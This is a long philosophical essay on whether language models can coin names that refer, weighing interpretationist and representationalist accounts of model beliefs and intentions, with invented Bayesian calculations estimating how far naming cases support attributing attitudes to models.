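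Stone and Stojnić think the text is about Robespierre whatever its author had in mind. They imagine a friend who gives much the same clues about "Marion Starlight" while thinking of Paul Barras, another politician of the period, whose life she has misremembered, and they judge that her text is still about Robespierre. But other players might equally well say that the answer was Barras and her clues were wrong. The placeholder view can also explain why her text seems to be about Robespierre, since he is the solution to the riddle she actually set.

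Stone and Stojnić's other example is more difficult for the selective denial. The friend draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to give the names the other way round. Stone and Stojnić hold that "Ted" still refers to the rooster, which is easier to accept here because the sentence explicitly pairs each name with an animal. A bibliotechnist who accepts that generated sentences have their ordinary meanings has little reason to make an exception when a model writes this one under its own picture.

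A blanket denial would also apply to star names such as J0645−1642, which a program generates by a rule that astronomers have adopted. The selective denial is therefore most plausible if it covers only new names that get no bearer from a definition, a label or a rule. "Marion Starlight" in the published text seems to be such a name if GPT-4 never picked anyone to bear it.

Even then, the name may later come to refer to someone. A couple's list of possible names for a baby contains names that aren't yet hers. If a user asks, "Was Marion Starlight a lawyer?" with Robespierre in mind, her inscription refers to him, and the model's later inscriptions can inherit their reference from hers. It is a little odd that the same string would change from a placeholder to a name during the conversation without any visible sign, but the user does the naming, as bibliotechnists would expect.

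### How much the appearance of meaning is worth

On all these views, the new names seem meaningful but are not. Lederman and Mahowald hold that when a text seems meaningful, this is some evidence that it is, although shapes made by the wind in sand can seem meaningful without being so. They count respecting this evidence as an advantage of their account of ordinary sentences. But they also say that a sentence a unigram model produces by luck means nothing, even though it seems meaningful, so the question is how strong the evidence is.

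An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(appearance | meaning) / P(appearance | no meaning).

People who know English automatically read English-looking strings as meaningful, whatever produced them. A text is therefore almost as likely to seem meaningful when it has no meaning as when it has one. If, for example, the probability of seeming meaningful were 0.99 for texts with meaning and 0.95 for texts without it, someone who was 50 per cent confident that a text had meaning would become only about 51 per cent confident on finding that it seemed meaningful.

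A considered judgement is better evidence than this first impression. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita, if she read a sentence in an ant's trail, would readily agree on reflection that the trail had no meaning. Many people who know how language models work do not agree that a chatbot's text has no meaning. Stone and Stojnić also show how cumbersome it is to avoid talk of meaning. Instead of saying that a chatbot's description of an essay was wrong, a critic would have to say that the chatbot produced text which readers tend to understand as an incorrect description. If these considered judgements were twice as likely when a text has a meaning as when it has none, they would raise someone's confidence that the text has a meaning from 50 per cent to 67. That increase may be too large, because people might keep talking this way just because it is convenient, as a defender of ersatz meaning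 would expect.

The selective denial leaves much less to explain away. Someone who holds it can accept that nearly all generated text is as meaningful as it seems, and reject only the impression that certain new names have bearers. People have often been wrong about whether a name has a bearer. Astronomers took "Vulcan" for the name of a planet that turned out not to exist, and a character's name in a novel looks exactly like a name in a biography. The impression is also simple to explain in the case of "Marion Starlight", since readers could easily mistake the solution of a riddle for the bearer of a name.

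The impression that a new name means something is harder to explain away in the picture example. Suppose a user asks the model to make Ombrel taller, and the new picture has a taller left tower. She then asks for a flag on Ombrel, and the flag appears on the same tower. The model's use of the name across several requests now gives her a reason, beyond how the text reads, to think that "Ombrel" stands for the left tower. A bibliotechnist can still say that the name refers to the tower because of her requests, or because of a convention about labels, but it is hard to maintain that "Ombrel" stands for nothing.

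## Interpretationism and the attitudes of language models

If "Ombrel" stands for the left tower and no person gave the tower that name, the obvious explanation is that the model did. Bibliotechnists can't accept this, because they hold that models have no intentions. For a system to have intentions, interpretationism requires only that attributing attitudes to it explains its behaviour well, whatever it is made of. On this view, whether language models have intentions depends on how well such attitudes explain the text they write.

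### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationism comes mainly from the American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett started from the ways we predict what things will do, and Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains them using a chess computer. We could take the physical stance and trace the currents in its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. We could take the design stance and expect it to do what its makers built it to do, which lets us predict that it will play legal chess but not which move it will make next. Or we could take the intentional stance and ask what the computer wants, such as our bishop, and what it believes, such as that we won't trade our queen for its knight. We then expect the move that would be rational given those attitudes.

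Dennett held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by attributing beliefs and desires to it really has beliefs. On this view, a belief is more like a character trait than an object in the head. Someone is conscientious if she keeps her promises and checks her work, and no single part of her brain has to store her conscientiousness. Whether a system has a belief is still a matter of fact, because its behaviour either shows the relevant pattern or doesn't.

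Davidson started from language. He imagined someone trying to understand Kurt, who speaks only German. She notices that Kurt accepts "Es regnet" as true mostly when it is raining nearby. But what Kurt accepts depends on what he believes as well as on what his words mean, so she has to work out both together. Davidson thought she could do this only by assuming that Kurt is mostly consistent and mostly right, an assumption known as the principle of charity.

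Dennett and Davidson both connect belief with rationality and truth, but in different ways. Dennett treats rationality as a working assumption that helps us predict what a creature will do. We credit it with the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive and what it needs, and the predictions get worse as the creature gets less rational. Davidson thought that what a belief is about depends on what usually causes it, so nobody could be wrong about most things. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) quotes his remark that "belief is in its nature veridical". Davidson also argued that creatures without language have no beliefs, because a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. By contrast, Dennett was willing to treat even a thermostat as a very simple believer.

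When Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationism is compatible with fish having attitudes, they follow Dennett more than Davidson. Language models are an awkward case for Davidson because they have the fluent language that he thought animals lacked, but little of the contact with things that normally gives beliefs their subject matter.

An interpreter can still apply his method to "Marion Starlight" by working out together what the name stands for and what GPT-4 believes. The principle of charity supports taking the name to stand for Robespierre, because nearly everything GPT-4 wrote is true of him.

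### Three tests of an explanation

Lederman and Mahowald use three criteria to decide whether attitudes explain some behaviour well. An explanation is accurate if its predictions are mostly right. It has power if it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can identify independently, and it is tractable if people can easily work out what it predicts. An explanation has to do well enough on the three combined, and the threshold may depend on the alternatives.

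Suppose we say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. This explanation is easy to apply but has almost no predictive power, since our only evidence that an apple wants to fall is that it falls. If we added that apples want to fall only when they are ripe, we would be wrong about every unripe apple that someone drops. The theory of gravity is harder to apply but gives far better predictions.

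By contrast, we can infer from the time of day and how much coffee the woman has already drunk that she probably wants some, before we see what she does. A complete physical description of her would be more accurate, but nobody could use one to predict whether she will stop at the café.

ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, can fool people for a while. Lederman and Mahowald say that its behaviour is better explained by treating it as a lookup table, although it actually recognised key phrases and put the user's words into stock replies. Someone who knows this can predict that if a user types "I am a kettle", ELIZA may ask how long she has been a kettle, which someone who thinks that ELIZA has beliefs would not expect. On interpretationism, the number of people fooled does not affect whether a system has beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a striking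 increase in how readily people attribute minds to AI systems, but they can be as wrong as someone who attributes desires to apples.

N-gram models fail for a similar reason. If a bigram model writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", it ends with "plays" because that word often follows "wrote" in its training text. This explanation is as easy to use as one that mentions beliefs, and it also predicts the model's mistakes.

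A language model's behaviour is harder to explain in this way. Suppose we tell one that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to list Lu's features. It might reply that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights and training text explain this reply, but nobody could use them to predict it. It is much easier to predict the reply by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such people. Attributing beliefs can help us predict replies even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

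However, bibliotechnists can offer a better rival explanation than the one about weights, namely that a model writes whatever would be likely to come next in human text. Anyone who reads a lot can use this to predict what the model will write. For example, texts about professors mention office hours, and texts that place a professor at Harvard place her office in Cambridge. In Lu's case, this explanation seems about as accurate and tractable as the one that appeals to beliefs.

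Frankish argues that we can predict ChatGPT's particular replies only by treating it as having beliefs about what the words mean. He asked it about the novelist Honoré de Balzac, and it replied that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it answered no. Frankish thinks the design stance predicts only that ChatGPT will reply suitably. He adds that if a model had been trained on a language we didn't know, we couldn't predict its particular replies at all.

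This last point shows that the person making the prediction has to understand the language, not that the model does. Someone who knows about Balzac can predict what an encyclopedia will say about his wedding without thinking that the encyclopedia has beliefs. But few texts discuss whether Balzac was in Rome that day. To work out how such a text would go on, we have to imagine a writer who knows that Balzac was in Berdychiv and that nobody can be in two places at once. The bibliotechnist's explanation therefore uses beliefs too, although they belong to an imaginary writer. Interpretationists will ask why we should deny that the model has beliefs if we can predict it only by imagining someone who has them.

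### What an intention would predict

The same two rival explanations apply to coined names. If we suppose that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can predict that it will say Starlight was a lawyer from Arras, that he had a brother who died on the same day, and that a player who guesses Saint-Just is wrong. We can't practically derive these predictions from a description of GPT-4's training text, objective and feedback. Two people could agree on that description and still disagree about whether GPT-4 will mention Arras.

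What GPT-4 intended should also affect how it responds to mistakes. Suppose a player points out that nobody on the Committee of Public Safety wrote a famous pamphlet against the monarchy. If GPT-4 intended the name for Robespierre, it should withdraw the clue about the pamphlet and keep using the name for him. If it intended the name for whoever fits the clues, it has no more reason to drop the clue about the pamphlet than the one about the Committee, and it might start describing Sieyès.

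However, a bibliotechnist can say that GPT-4 writes what is likely to come next in a riddle, and people who write riddles usually have somebody in mind. This explanation also predicts the mentions of Arras and the brother, and perhaps the withdrawn clue. The two explanations predict different results if we repeatedly regenerate the text from an early point, because only a model that has already settled on Robespierre should describe him every time.

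The experiments on hidden choices mostly support the bibliotechnist, unless the model has written its choice down. This matters for interpretationists because, on the usual view, the intention has to exist when the name is introduced. If attributing the intention to GPT-4 at that point leads to worse predictions than the rival explanation does, GPT-4 didn't yet have it by the interpretationists' own standard. It might acquire the intention later, once the clues have narrowed the options and its answers have become stable.

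If the choice is in a reasoning trace, attributing the intention to the model predicts what follows very well. So does the hypothesis that the model continues its text plausibly, since people who write down a plan usually follow it. When two explanations do equally well, the three tests do not determine whether the model has the attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald leave room for either answer, because they say that how good an explanation must be may depend on its competitors.

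### A single desire

Frankish adopts an interpretationist approach partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt. Even so, he concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. On his view, a chatbot has beliefs but only one desire, which is to play the "chat game" by making suitable moves in a conversation. A person who answers a question usually wants to help, but we don't have to suppose that a chatbot does, because the desire to reply suitably already explains its behavior.

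This applies Dennett's rule that we should attribute no more than we need for prediction. A thermostat can't tell rooms and boilers from other things, so at most it believes that something is too something, not that the room is too hot. Similarly, perhaps GPT-4 wants only to write something that passes for a good riddle, and has no intention about Robespierre.

But a system with one overall aim can also have more specific intentions. A chess computer aims only to win, yet Frankish himself says that we predict its moves by asking whether it wants to capture our bishop. If a user asks for a riddle about a real person under an invented name, the suitable move is to pick someone and use the name for that person. A woman who plays the same game only for the prize money still has someone in mind when she makes up a name.

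The answer depends on what counts as a suitable move. A chatbot might produce names only to be convincing, like an actor playing a priest at a christening. We could test for this by having a player confidently make the wrong guess, Saint-Just. A model that wanted only a smooth conversation might congratulate her, and then an intention to use the name for Robespierre would explain nothing. If the model corrected her across many versions of the conversation, we would have some reason to attribute that intention to it.

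### Likely words and true beliefs

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines that Alice asks both her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both say Burundi. Bob knows this, but the model behind the chatbot only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, we can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim that anyone could know to be true.

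The distinction is correct, and interpretationists can accept it. They ask whether a belief about Burundi would explain the rest of what the system does, and they don't claim that computing a probability for "Burundi" is itself such a belief. A model that believes Burundi is south of Rwanda should also say that someone driving from Rwanda to Burundi has to go south, and that someone going from Burundi to Rwanda has to go north. Nothing like this follows from a model's completing a nursery rhyme. The test of power is meant to detect this difference.

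Cappelen and Dever complain that many sceptics reason from "a language model predicts words" to "a language model *just* predicts words". They point out that Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he was just a basketball player. Shanahan is more careful. He separates the bare model from the whole system built around it, and allows that such a system could in principle have beliefs. He denies them to a simple chatbot on the grounds that it has no way to check what it says. A person checking a claim about geography can look at a map, ask someone who knows the region or argue the matter out with someone else. A chatbot that only exchanges text with a user cannot do most of this, so on Shanahan's view it can't use "true" and "false" as we do.

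Many current systems search the web, run programs and examine images, so this objection is weaker now than it was in 2022. Its strength has also always depended on the subject. Historians, for example, check claims about Robespierre mostly by reading, which a system with a search tool can also do. In the picture example, the tower is in the conversation, and a model can compare what it wrote about Ombrel with what it drew.

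Shanahan treats the intentional stance as useful shorthand. We say that a phone thinks we are in the car park, but we don't mean it literally. Against this sort of view, Dennett argued that there is no principled way to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it convenient to treat as having them. If he was wrong, then predicting a model's behaviour well by attributing attitudes to it is not enough to establish that it has them. DeVita thinks he was wrong, and argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

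### Unstable answers and borrowed characters

Attitudes explain behaviour only if the behaviour is reasonably consistent. Lederman and Mahowald would no longer credit a model with beliefs about Lu if it contradicted itself in answer to every further question about Lu. If it did this on every subject, they would say it had no beliefs at all. Occasional failures are less serious, because people also shiver, misspeak and remember things that never happened, and we explain this by biology without concluding that they have no beliefs.

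In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have attitudes. A slight change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that traits such as truthfulness can hold steady in some contexts and mirror the context in others.

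One could reply that a model does have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. But this goal might explain no more than an apple's desire to fall. Unless we can say in advance what will please a given user, we can describe anything the model says as an attempt to please her.

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that each conversation involves a separate agent. If someone asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. This fits coined names well, because a name like "Marion Starlight" is rarely used after the conversation in which it appears, and the intention behind it wouldn't have to last any longer. But the suggestion doesn't account for contradictions within a single conversation.

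It also helps with the question of who has the intention. A single copy of a model can serve thousands of users at once. If "Marion Starlight" stood for Robespierre in one conversation and for Mozart in another, a single agent behind both would have conflicting intentions about the same name. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* proposes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware.

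This entity may still be only a character. Suppose the narrator of a novel is a doctor who calls one of his patients "Mrs Vane" to protect her privacy. Within the story his intention gives her the name, but no real person has named anybody. Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles, and if GPT-4 was playing someone who sets riddles, perhaps only that character intended anything.

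We can distinguish the doctor's attitudes from the novelist's because the novelist also acts outside the book, signing contracts and giving interviews, and her own beliefs and desires explain those actions. Interpretationists can look for something similar in a model, such as a preference that shows up whatever character it plays. If they find one, the comparison with a novelist holds. Otherwise, there is no author behind the character, and only the pattern in the conversation needs explaining. A thoroughgoing interpretationist would then say that the riddle-setter is the agent.

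Chalmers is more cautious, and speaks of "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if it meets interpretationists' conditions for belief, whether or not those conditions are enough for genuine belief. Bibliotechnists might use this idea to argue that a model can name the tower without a genuine intention. A quasi-intention can introduce a name, they could say, because it settles how the system will use the name and what would count as a mistake about its bearer. But they would then be explaining the model by treating it as though it were an agent, which the comparison with libraries was supposed to make unnecessary.

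### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block judged that such a machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

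Block's machine makes none of the mistakes that expose ELIZA. We would need its table to predict it from its mechanism, and nobody could build or search such a table. Even if a conversation of 500 words had only ten sensible continuations at each word, the table would need about 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Attitudes would therefore be the only usable explanation of what the machine says, and by the three tests it seems to have attitudes.

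An interpretationist can accept this and add that Block was talking about intelligence, and that attitudes require less. She can also say that we shouldn't judge a theory by a machine that could never exist. But many people will find it obvious that printing stored lines involves no intention, and for them the example shows that how a system produces its behaviour matters.

This helps bibliotechnists less than one might expect. Block's machine is a kind of library, and if one of its conversations contains "Marion Starlight", the programmer who wrote that conversation decided whom the name stands for. But nobody wrote GPT-4's riddle in advance. If we deny attitudes to Block's machine because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand, that reason doesn't apply to GPT-4.

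Research into the inner workings of models might also produce a better explanation than the one that appeals to attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald doubt this. They compare such research with neuroscience, pointing out that people still explain each other's behaviour by their beliefs, and they note that the methods for studying models often require training further complex models. They are probably right that no complete account of a model's computations will be simple enough to use in conversation, but an incomplete account might be enough. Suppose researchers found that GPT-4 bases each clue on whichever historical figure the previous clue most strongly suggests. This account would be easy to apply, and it would predict that some riddles start with Robespierre and drift towards Sieyès. The intention would then be a worse explanation, for the same reason that beliefs are a worse explanation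 of ELIZA's behaviour.

Findings about a model's inner workings could also support attributing attitudes to it. Researchers traced how a model planned to end a line with "rabbit", and their account makes it more natural to speak of a plan.

### Looking for an intention inside the model

Many philosophers think that whether a system has beliefs depends on what goes on inside it. According to representationalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Block's machine would not meet this requirement, because nothing in it represents Robespierre as a person it could draw conclusions about.

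Goldstein and Levinstein review what various theories require of a representation and argue that language models meet all of these requirements. Depending on the theory, an internal state might have to carry information about a thing, affect what the system does, support reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT's internal record of the board, from which a separate program, called a probe, could read the state of each square with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. The model also played equally well after one of Othello's four possible opening moves was removed from its training games and then used to start a game, so it cannot simply have memorised games.

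Representations alone don't give a system beliefs, let alone intentions. To have beliefs and desires, it must also be disposed to act on its representations, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence that language models are so disposed as inconclusive. They are impressed by agents that write software, which often list the steps of a plan, carry them out and revise them when a test fails. But users set these agents' goals, nothing carries over between sessions, and training may have left the agents with competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires.

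Users setting the goals doesn't seem to matter for names, since an employee whose boss tells her to name a new biscuit still names it. The patchwork is more worrying, because a model might have an internal state about Robespierre that influences its next clue and then gives way to some other tendency.

Friedman and Duede describe how researchers could try to identify attitudes inside a model. They would start with the typical roles of belief, desire and intention, then check whether some internal state plays exactly one of them. An intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" would have to connect the name with the man, not merely make him the topic. It would guide every later use of the name and persist when the conversation changed topic. If researchers altered the state so that it pointed to Danton, the model's later sentences using "Starlight" should describe Danton, while its sentences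 using "Robespierre" should stay the same.

Even this would not be quite enough, because a record of a pairing already in the text would behave in much the same way, and such a record is more like a memory than an intention. An intention would have to exist before the text connected the name with Robespierre, and help cause that connection. A reasoning trace adds a complication, since the model may write its decision down without having reached it beforehand. Representationalists would then have to say whether a written note can be part of a system's mind.

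In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede argue that these methods are too fragile to settle whether models have attitudes, and that research on models' inner workings must be grounded in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful. They think the question will be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, whereas its behaviour provides much less evidence than a person's does.

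### Starting from what models seem to do

Cappelen and Dever object to starting from any theory of mind. They begin with what they regard as simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France and tells us it is Paris. They then argue that whatever understands English questions knows what English words mean, that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. They also argue that answering is an action and that whatever acts has intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

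They claim only that an action is strong evidence of an intention, not that these links hold by definition. The argument extends easily to coined names. GPT-4 picked a historical person and made up a name for him. Picking and naming are actions, so GPT-4 probably had intentions.

Bibliotechnists will say that the description begs the question, since they deny that GPT-4 picked anyone. Stone and Stojnić agree with earlier critics that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions. Cappelen and Dever answer that we also learn about other people's minds by watching and listening to them, without first settling on a theory or examining their brains.

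That is a fair point about many of their examples, but coined names show how an apparent observation can be mistaken. Readers of the riddle would think GPT-4 had picked Robespierre at the start. But if it would have described someone else when rerun from just after the invented name, it had not picked anyone by then. We can test this without examining the model's internals or accepting any theory of belief. Cappelen and Dever allow that strong evidence can defeat the inference from an action to an intention, whereas here the evidence would count against the observation that GPT-4 picked Robespierre at the start.

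### How little an attitude requires

The novel reference problem requires far less of language models than being on a par with humans. On the kind of interpretationism that Lederman and Mahowald describe, a fish has a belief about where food is if that belief helps to explain where it swims. The theory doesn't require the fish to be intelligent or conscious. Cappelen and Dever, who claim much more for ChatGPT, also leave consciousness out of their argument. If a language model has beliefs in the interpretationist sense, it doesn't follow that it feels anything, that its goals last beyond a conversation, or that it will soon outthink us.

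To refer with a new name, a model needs attitudes with the right content, not just attitudes of some kind, since fish may have attitudes too and they do not name anything. Under Dennett's rule, we should attribute the most modest content that the behaviour allows. GPT-4 may have intended only to write "Marion Starlight" wherever "Robespierre" would have been suitable, which predicts almost exactly the same text as an intention to refer to Robespierre himself.

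An intention to put one word in place of another might be enough to introduce the new name. Lederman and Mahowald allow that a model could name Robespierre by intending to refer to whatever "Robespierre" refers to, and the intention to replace a word is only a little weaker. The old name would supply the connection to the man, as bibliotechnists say it does in ordinary generated text. The tower in the model's drawing has no old name, but the model could intend to write "Ombrel" whenever it describes that part of the drawing. These intentions are very modest, but bibliotechnists would still have to deny that models have them.

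## How strongly the cases support attitudes

Lederman and Mahowald give two arguments for treating coined names as evidence of intentions, though their published paper does not sharply separate them. One starts from how a model behaves when it uses a new name, and the other from the claim that the name refers. Because their premises differ, an objection to one argument may not affect the other.

### Two arguments

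The explanatory argument applies interpretationism to naming:

1. A model's use of the names it coins is well explained by supposing that it intends each name for a particular thing.
2. A system has an intention if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has it.
3. So the model intends each name for a particular thing.

The semantic argument applies a theory of names:

1. The names that the model coins refer to particular things.
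2. A name comes to refer to a thing only if someone introduces it with the intention of using it for that thing.
3. No human being had a suitable intention about these names.
4. So the model had one.

The explanatory argument does not depend on any claim about meaning. Astronomers who searched for Vulcan intended the name for a planet near the Sun, and this intention explains what they did, although the name refers to nothing. Likewise, someone who thinks that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody can still ask whether an intention explains why GPT-4 would mention Arras and reject the guess "Saint-Just". In their February 2024 draft, Lederman and Mahowald suggest that GPT-4 intended the new name to be equivalent to "Robespierre". This equivalence is a relation between two words, so their suggestion leaves open whether either refers.

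The explanatory argument doesn't require a new name either. When the tortoise's owner asks for a poem about Bramblewick, an intention to use the name for the tortoise may explain the model's use of it well. The semantic argument doesn't apply here, because the owner named the tortoise.

The semantic argument does not depend on interpretationism. A representationalist, who thinks an intention is a certain kind of internal state, can accept all three premises. She would then have to conclude that GPT-4 contains such a state, although nobody has found one. She might reasonably doubt that a theory of names could establish this, and re-examine the premises.

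Evidence about hidden choices affects the two arguments differently. If GPT-4 sometimes described Mozart when rerun from just after the invented name, that would directly undermine the explanatory argument. It would undermine the semantic argument only by giving us reason to doubt that the name refers to Robespierre.

### How the conclusion changed

Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion became more cautious during 2024. In the abstract of their February draft, they wrote that the naming cases could be explained if models "possessed a limited form of agency", by which they meant beliefs, desires and intentions. They dropped the mention of agency from the published abstract.

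In the February draft, Lederman and Mahowald address anyone with "even some degree of confidence in interpretationism". They argue that the cases are direct evidence that models have attitudes if interpretationism is true, so a reader who thinks it might be true should become more confident that models have attitudes. This reasoning uses only the explanatory argument. In a footnote, they remark that any of the usual theories of naming can be extended to models if models have attitudes.

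The February reasoning follows from a simple formula. If A is the claim that the model has attitudes and I is interpretationism, then

P(A) = P(A | I) P(I) + P(A | not I) P(not I).

Suppose a reader gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3 (the numbers here are invented). She thinks the chance that models have attitudes is 0.4 if interpretationism is true and 0.1 if it is false, so her overall probability that they have attitudes is 0.19. If the naming cases raise the 0.4 to 0.6 and change nothing else, her overall probability rises to 0.25.

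The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changes. A reader who is sure that models have no attitudes may become less confident in interpretationism when she learns that it implies that they do. DeVita reasons this way, complaining that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. If her confidence in interpretationism fell from 0.3 to 0.18, the reader's overall probability that models have attitudes would return to 0.19.

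Lederman and Mahowald revised the preprint again on 3 June 2024. In the journal version, published that September, they add the semantic argument but draw a weaker conclusion, that the problem provides "some evidence" of attitudes "as these attitudes are understood by interpretationists". The February abstract presented the naming cases as evidence for attitudes. According to the published abstract, interpretationists may already hold that models have attitudes, and "thus have a simple solution to the novel reference problem".

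The qualification about interpretationists suits the explanatory argument, which relies on their theory of what an intention is. It fits the semantic argument badly, because if naming requires an intention, it requires whatever an intention really is. Someone who thinks that naming needs real intentions, and that real intentions need consciousness, will not accept that a pattern in behaviour is enough for naming. Lederman and Mahowald repeat the conclusion without the qualification in the final section of the published paper.

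They add there that the evidence also supports views such as interpretationism. This would be circular if they had used interpretationism to establish that models have attitudes. The semantic argument establishes this without interpretationism, so the result can lend some support to a theory that predicted it.

### The semantic argument in numbers

The semantic argument is valid, so anyone who is certain of its premises should be certain of its conclusion. Nobody is in that position, and Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the cases should raise our confidence. Bayes' rule shows by how much. If R is the claim that the coined name refers, then

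P(A | R) = P(R | A) P(A) / [P(R | A) P(A) + P(R | not A) P(not A)].

Suppose that before considering names, we give a 0.2 probability to the model having attitudes, and that if it has them, there is a 0.9 probability that the name refers. If the name does refer, how probable attitudes become depends on how likely the name was to refer without them. All the figures in this calculation are invented.

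| Chance that the name refers if the model has no attitudes | Overall chance that it refers | Chance of attitudes, given that it refers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The top row is the strict version of the argument, in which a name can't refer unless the model intended it to. The probability that the model has attitudes roughly doubles, from 0.2 to 0.43, if the probability of a name referring without them is 0.3, but it hardly changes if that probability is 0.8. So the strength of the argument depends almost entirely on this second probability.

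That figure has to cover every way this might happen. Lederman and Mahowald criticise the alternatives one at a time, but at least one of several doubtful explanations may well be adequate. Five of them are a definition in inherited words, a convention for labels, the designers' purpose, the user's intention and what a reader could learn. If each had only a 0.2 chance of being adequate, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The probability of attitudes would then rise only from 0.2 to 0.25. The explanations are probably not independent, since a philosopher who rejects one may reject others for the same reason, and that would make the combined chance smaller.

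The 0.9 is also generous for some cases. A model could have many beliefs and desires and still not have settled on Robespierre when it wrote "Marion Starlight". If we lower the 0.9 to 0.5 and keep the chance without attitudes at 0.3, the result falls from 0.43 to 0.29.

If a model writes "I'll call Robespierre Marion Starlight" in its reasoning trace, the name is much more likely to refer. But that sentence is also a written definition, which is the best available explanation of the reference that doesn't appeal to attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald would be helped most by a case where a model uses "Ombrel" for the same tower many times without a definition, a label, or a user whose requests could tie the name to the tower.

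### How sure we are that the name refers

So far the calculation has treated it as certain that the name refers. What we actually observe is a text, and that the name in it refers to Robespierre is a judgement about the text, which many philosophers reject. A rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey covers evidence of this uncertain kind. If q is our new probability that the name refers, our new probability of attitudes is

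q × P(A | R) + (1 − q) × P(A | not R).

In the table's 0.3 row, P(A | R) is 0.43 and P(A | not R) is 0.03. We started with a 0.42 chance that the name refers. If reading GPT-4's riddle raises that chance only to 0.5, the probability of attitudes rises from 0.2 to 0.23. If it raises the chance to 0.9, the probability of attitudes rises to 0.39.

A model's weights and prompt fix the probability of every token, so a bibliotechnist and an interpretationist who knew them would expect the same riddle. They disagree about how to interpret the riddle, but its text gives them no evidence for either view.

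The reader's reason for thinking that the name refers also matters. Jeffrey's rule applies only if q changes while P(A | R) and P(A | not R) stay the same. Suppose the reader pictures GPT-4 choosing Robespierre and hiding him behind a false name, and concludes that the name must be his. She has become more confident that the name refers *because* she has attributed an intention to the model. If she then uses the name as evidence of that intention, she counts the same thought twice. To use the semantic argument properly, she needs another reason to think that the name refers, such as having learned something about the tower from sentences about Ombrel.

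Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a similar premise about intentions but reason in the opposite direction, from the absence of intentions to the absence of meaning. Suppose someone thinks the probability that a model has attitudes is 0.01, and the probability that a name it coins refers if it has none is only 0.1. She should expect the name to refer with a probability of about 0.11, and finding that it looks meaningful will probably not persuade her that it refers. She can agree with Lederman and Mahowald about what naming requires and still reject their conclusion, because she is surer about what models lack than about what the riddle means. Bayes' rule can't settle which of these deserves more confidence.

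### What new names add for an interpretationist

An interpretationist may already have decided that models have attitudes before considering the Marion Starlight example. Lederman and Mahowald give other evidence for attitudes before they return to names. They cite studies in which models had some success at solving mathematical word problems, tracking the things a text mentions, and reasoning about social situations, and they think beliefs offer the more tractable explanation of each.

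More recent evidence better suits the interpretationist's purpose. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to differently worded questions about the same uncertain fact. Their three settings concerned whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

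For each of 500 cases per setting, they asked a model 16 things. Some questions called for a probability. Others called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, or whether to accept a bet at stated odds. If z is the inferred degree of belief, their formula for a yes-or-no decision is

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are estimated separately for each question. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's probability answers and used it to predict its decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the true answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Less capable models did much worse. Allowing two numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

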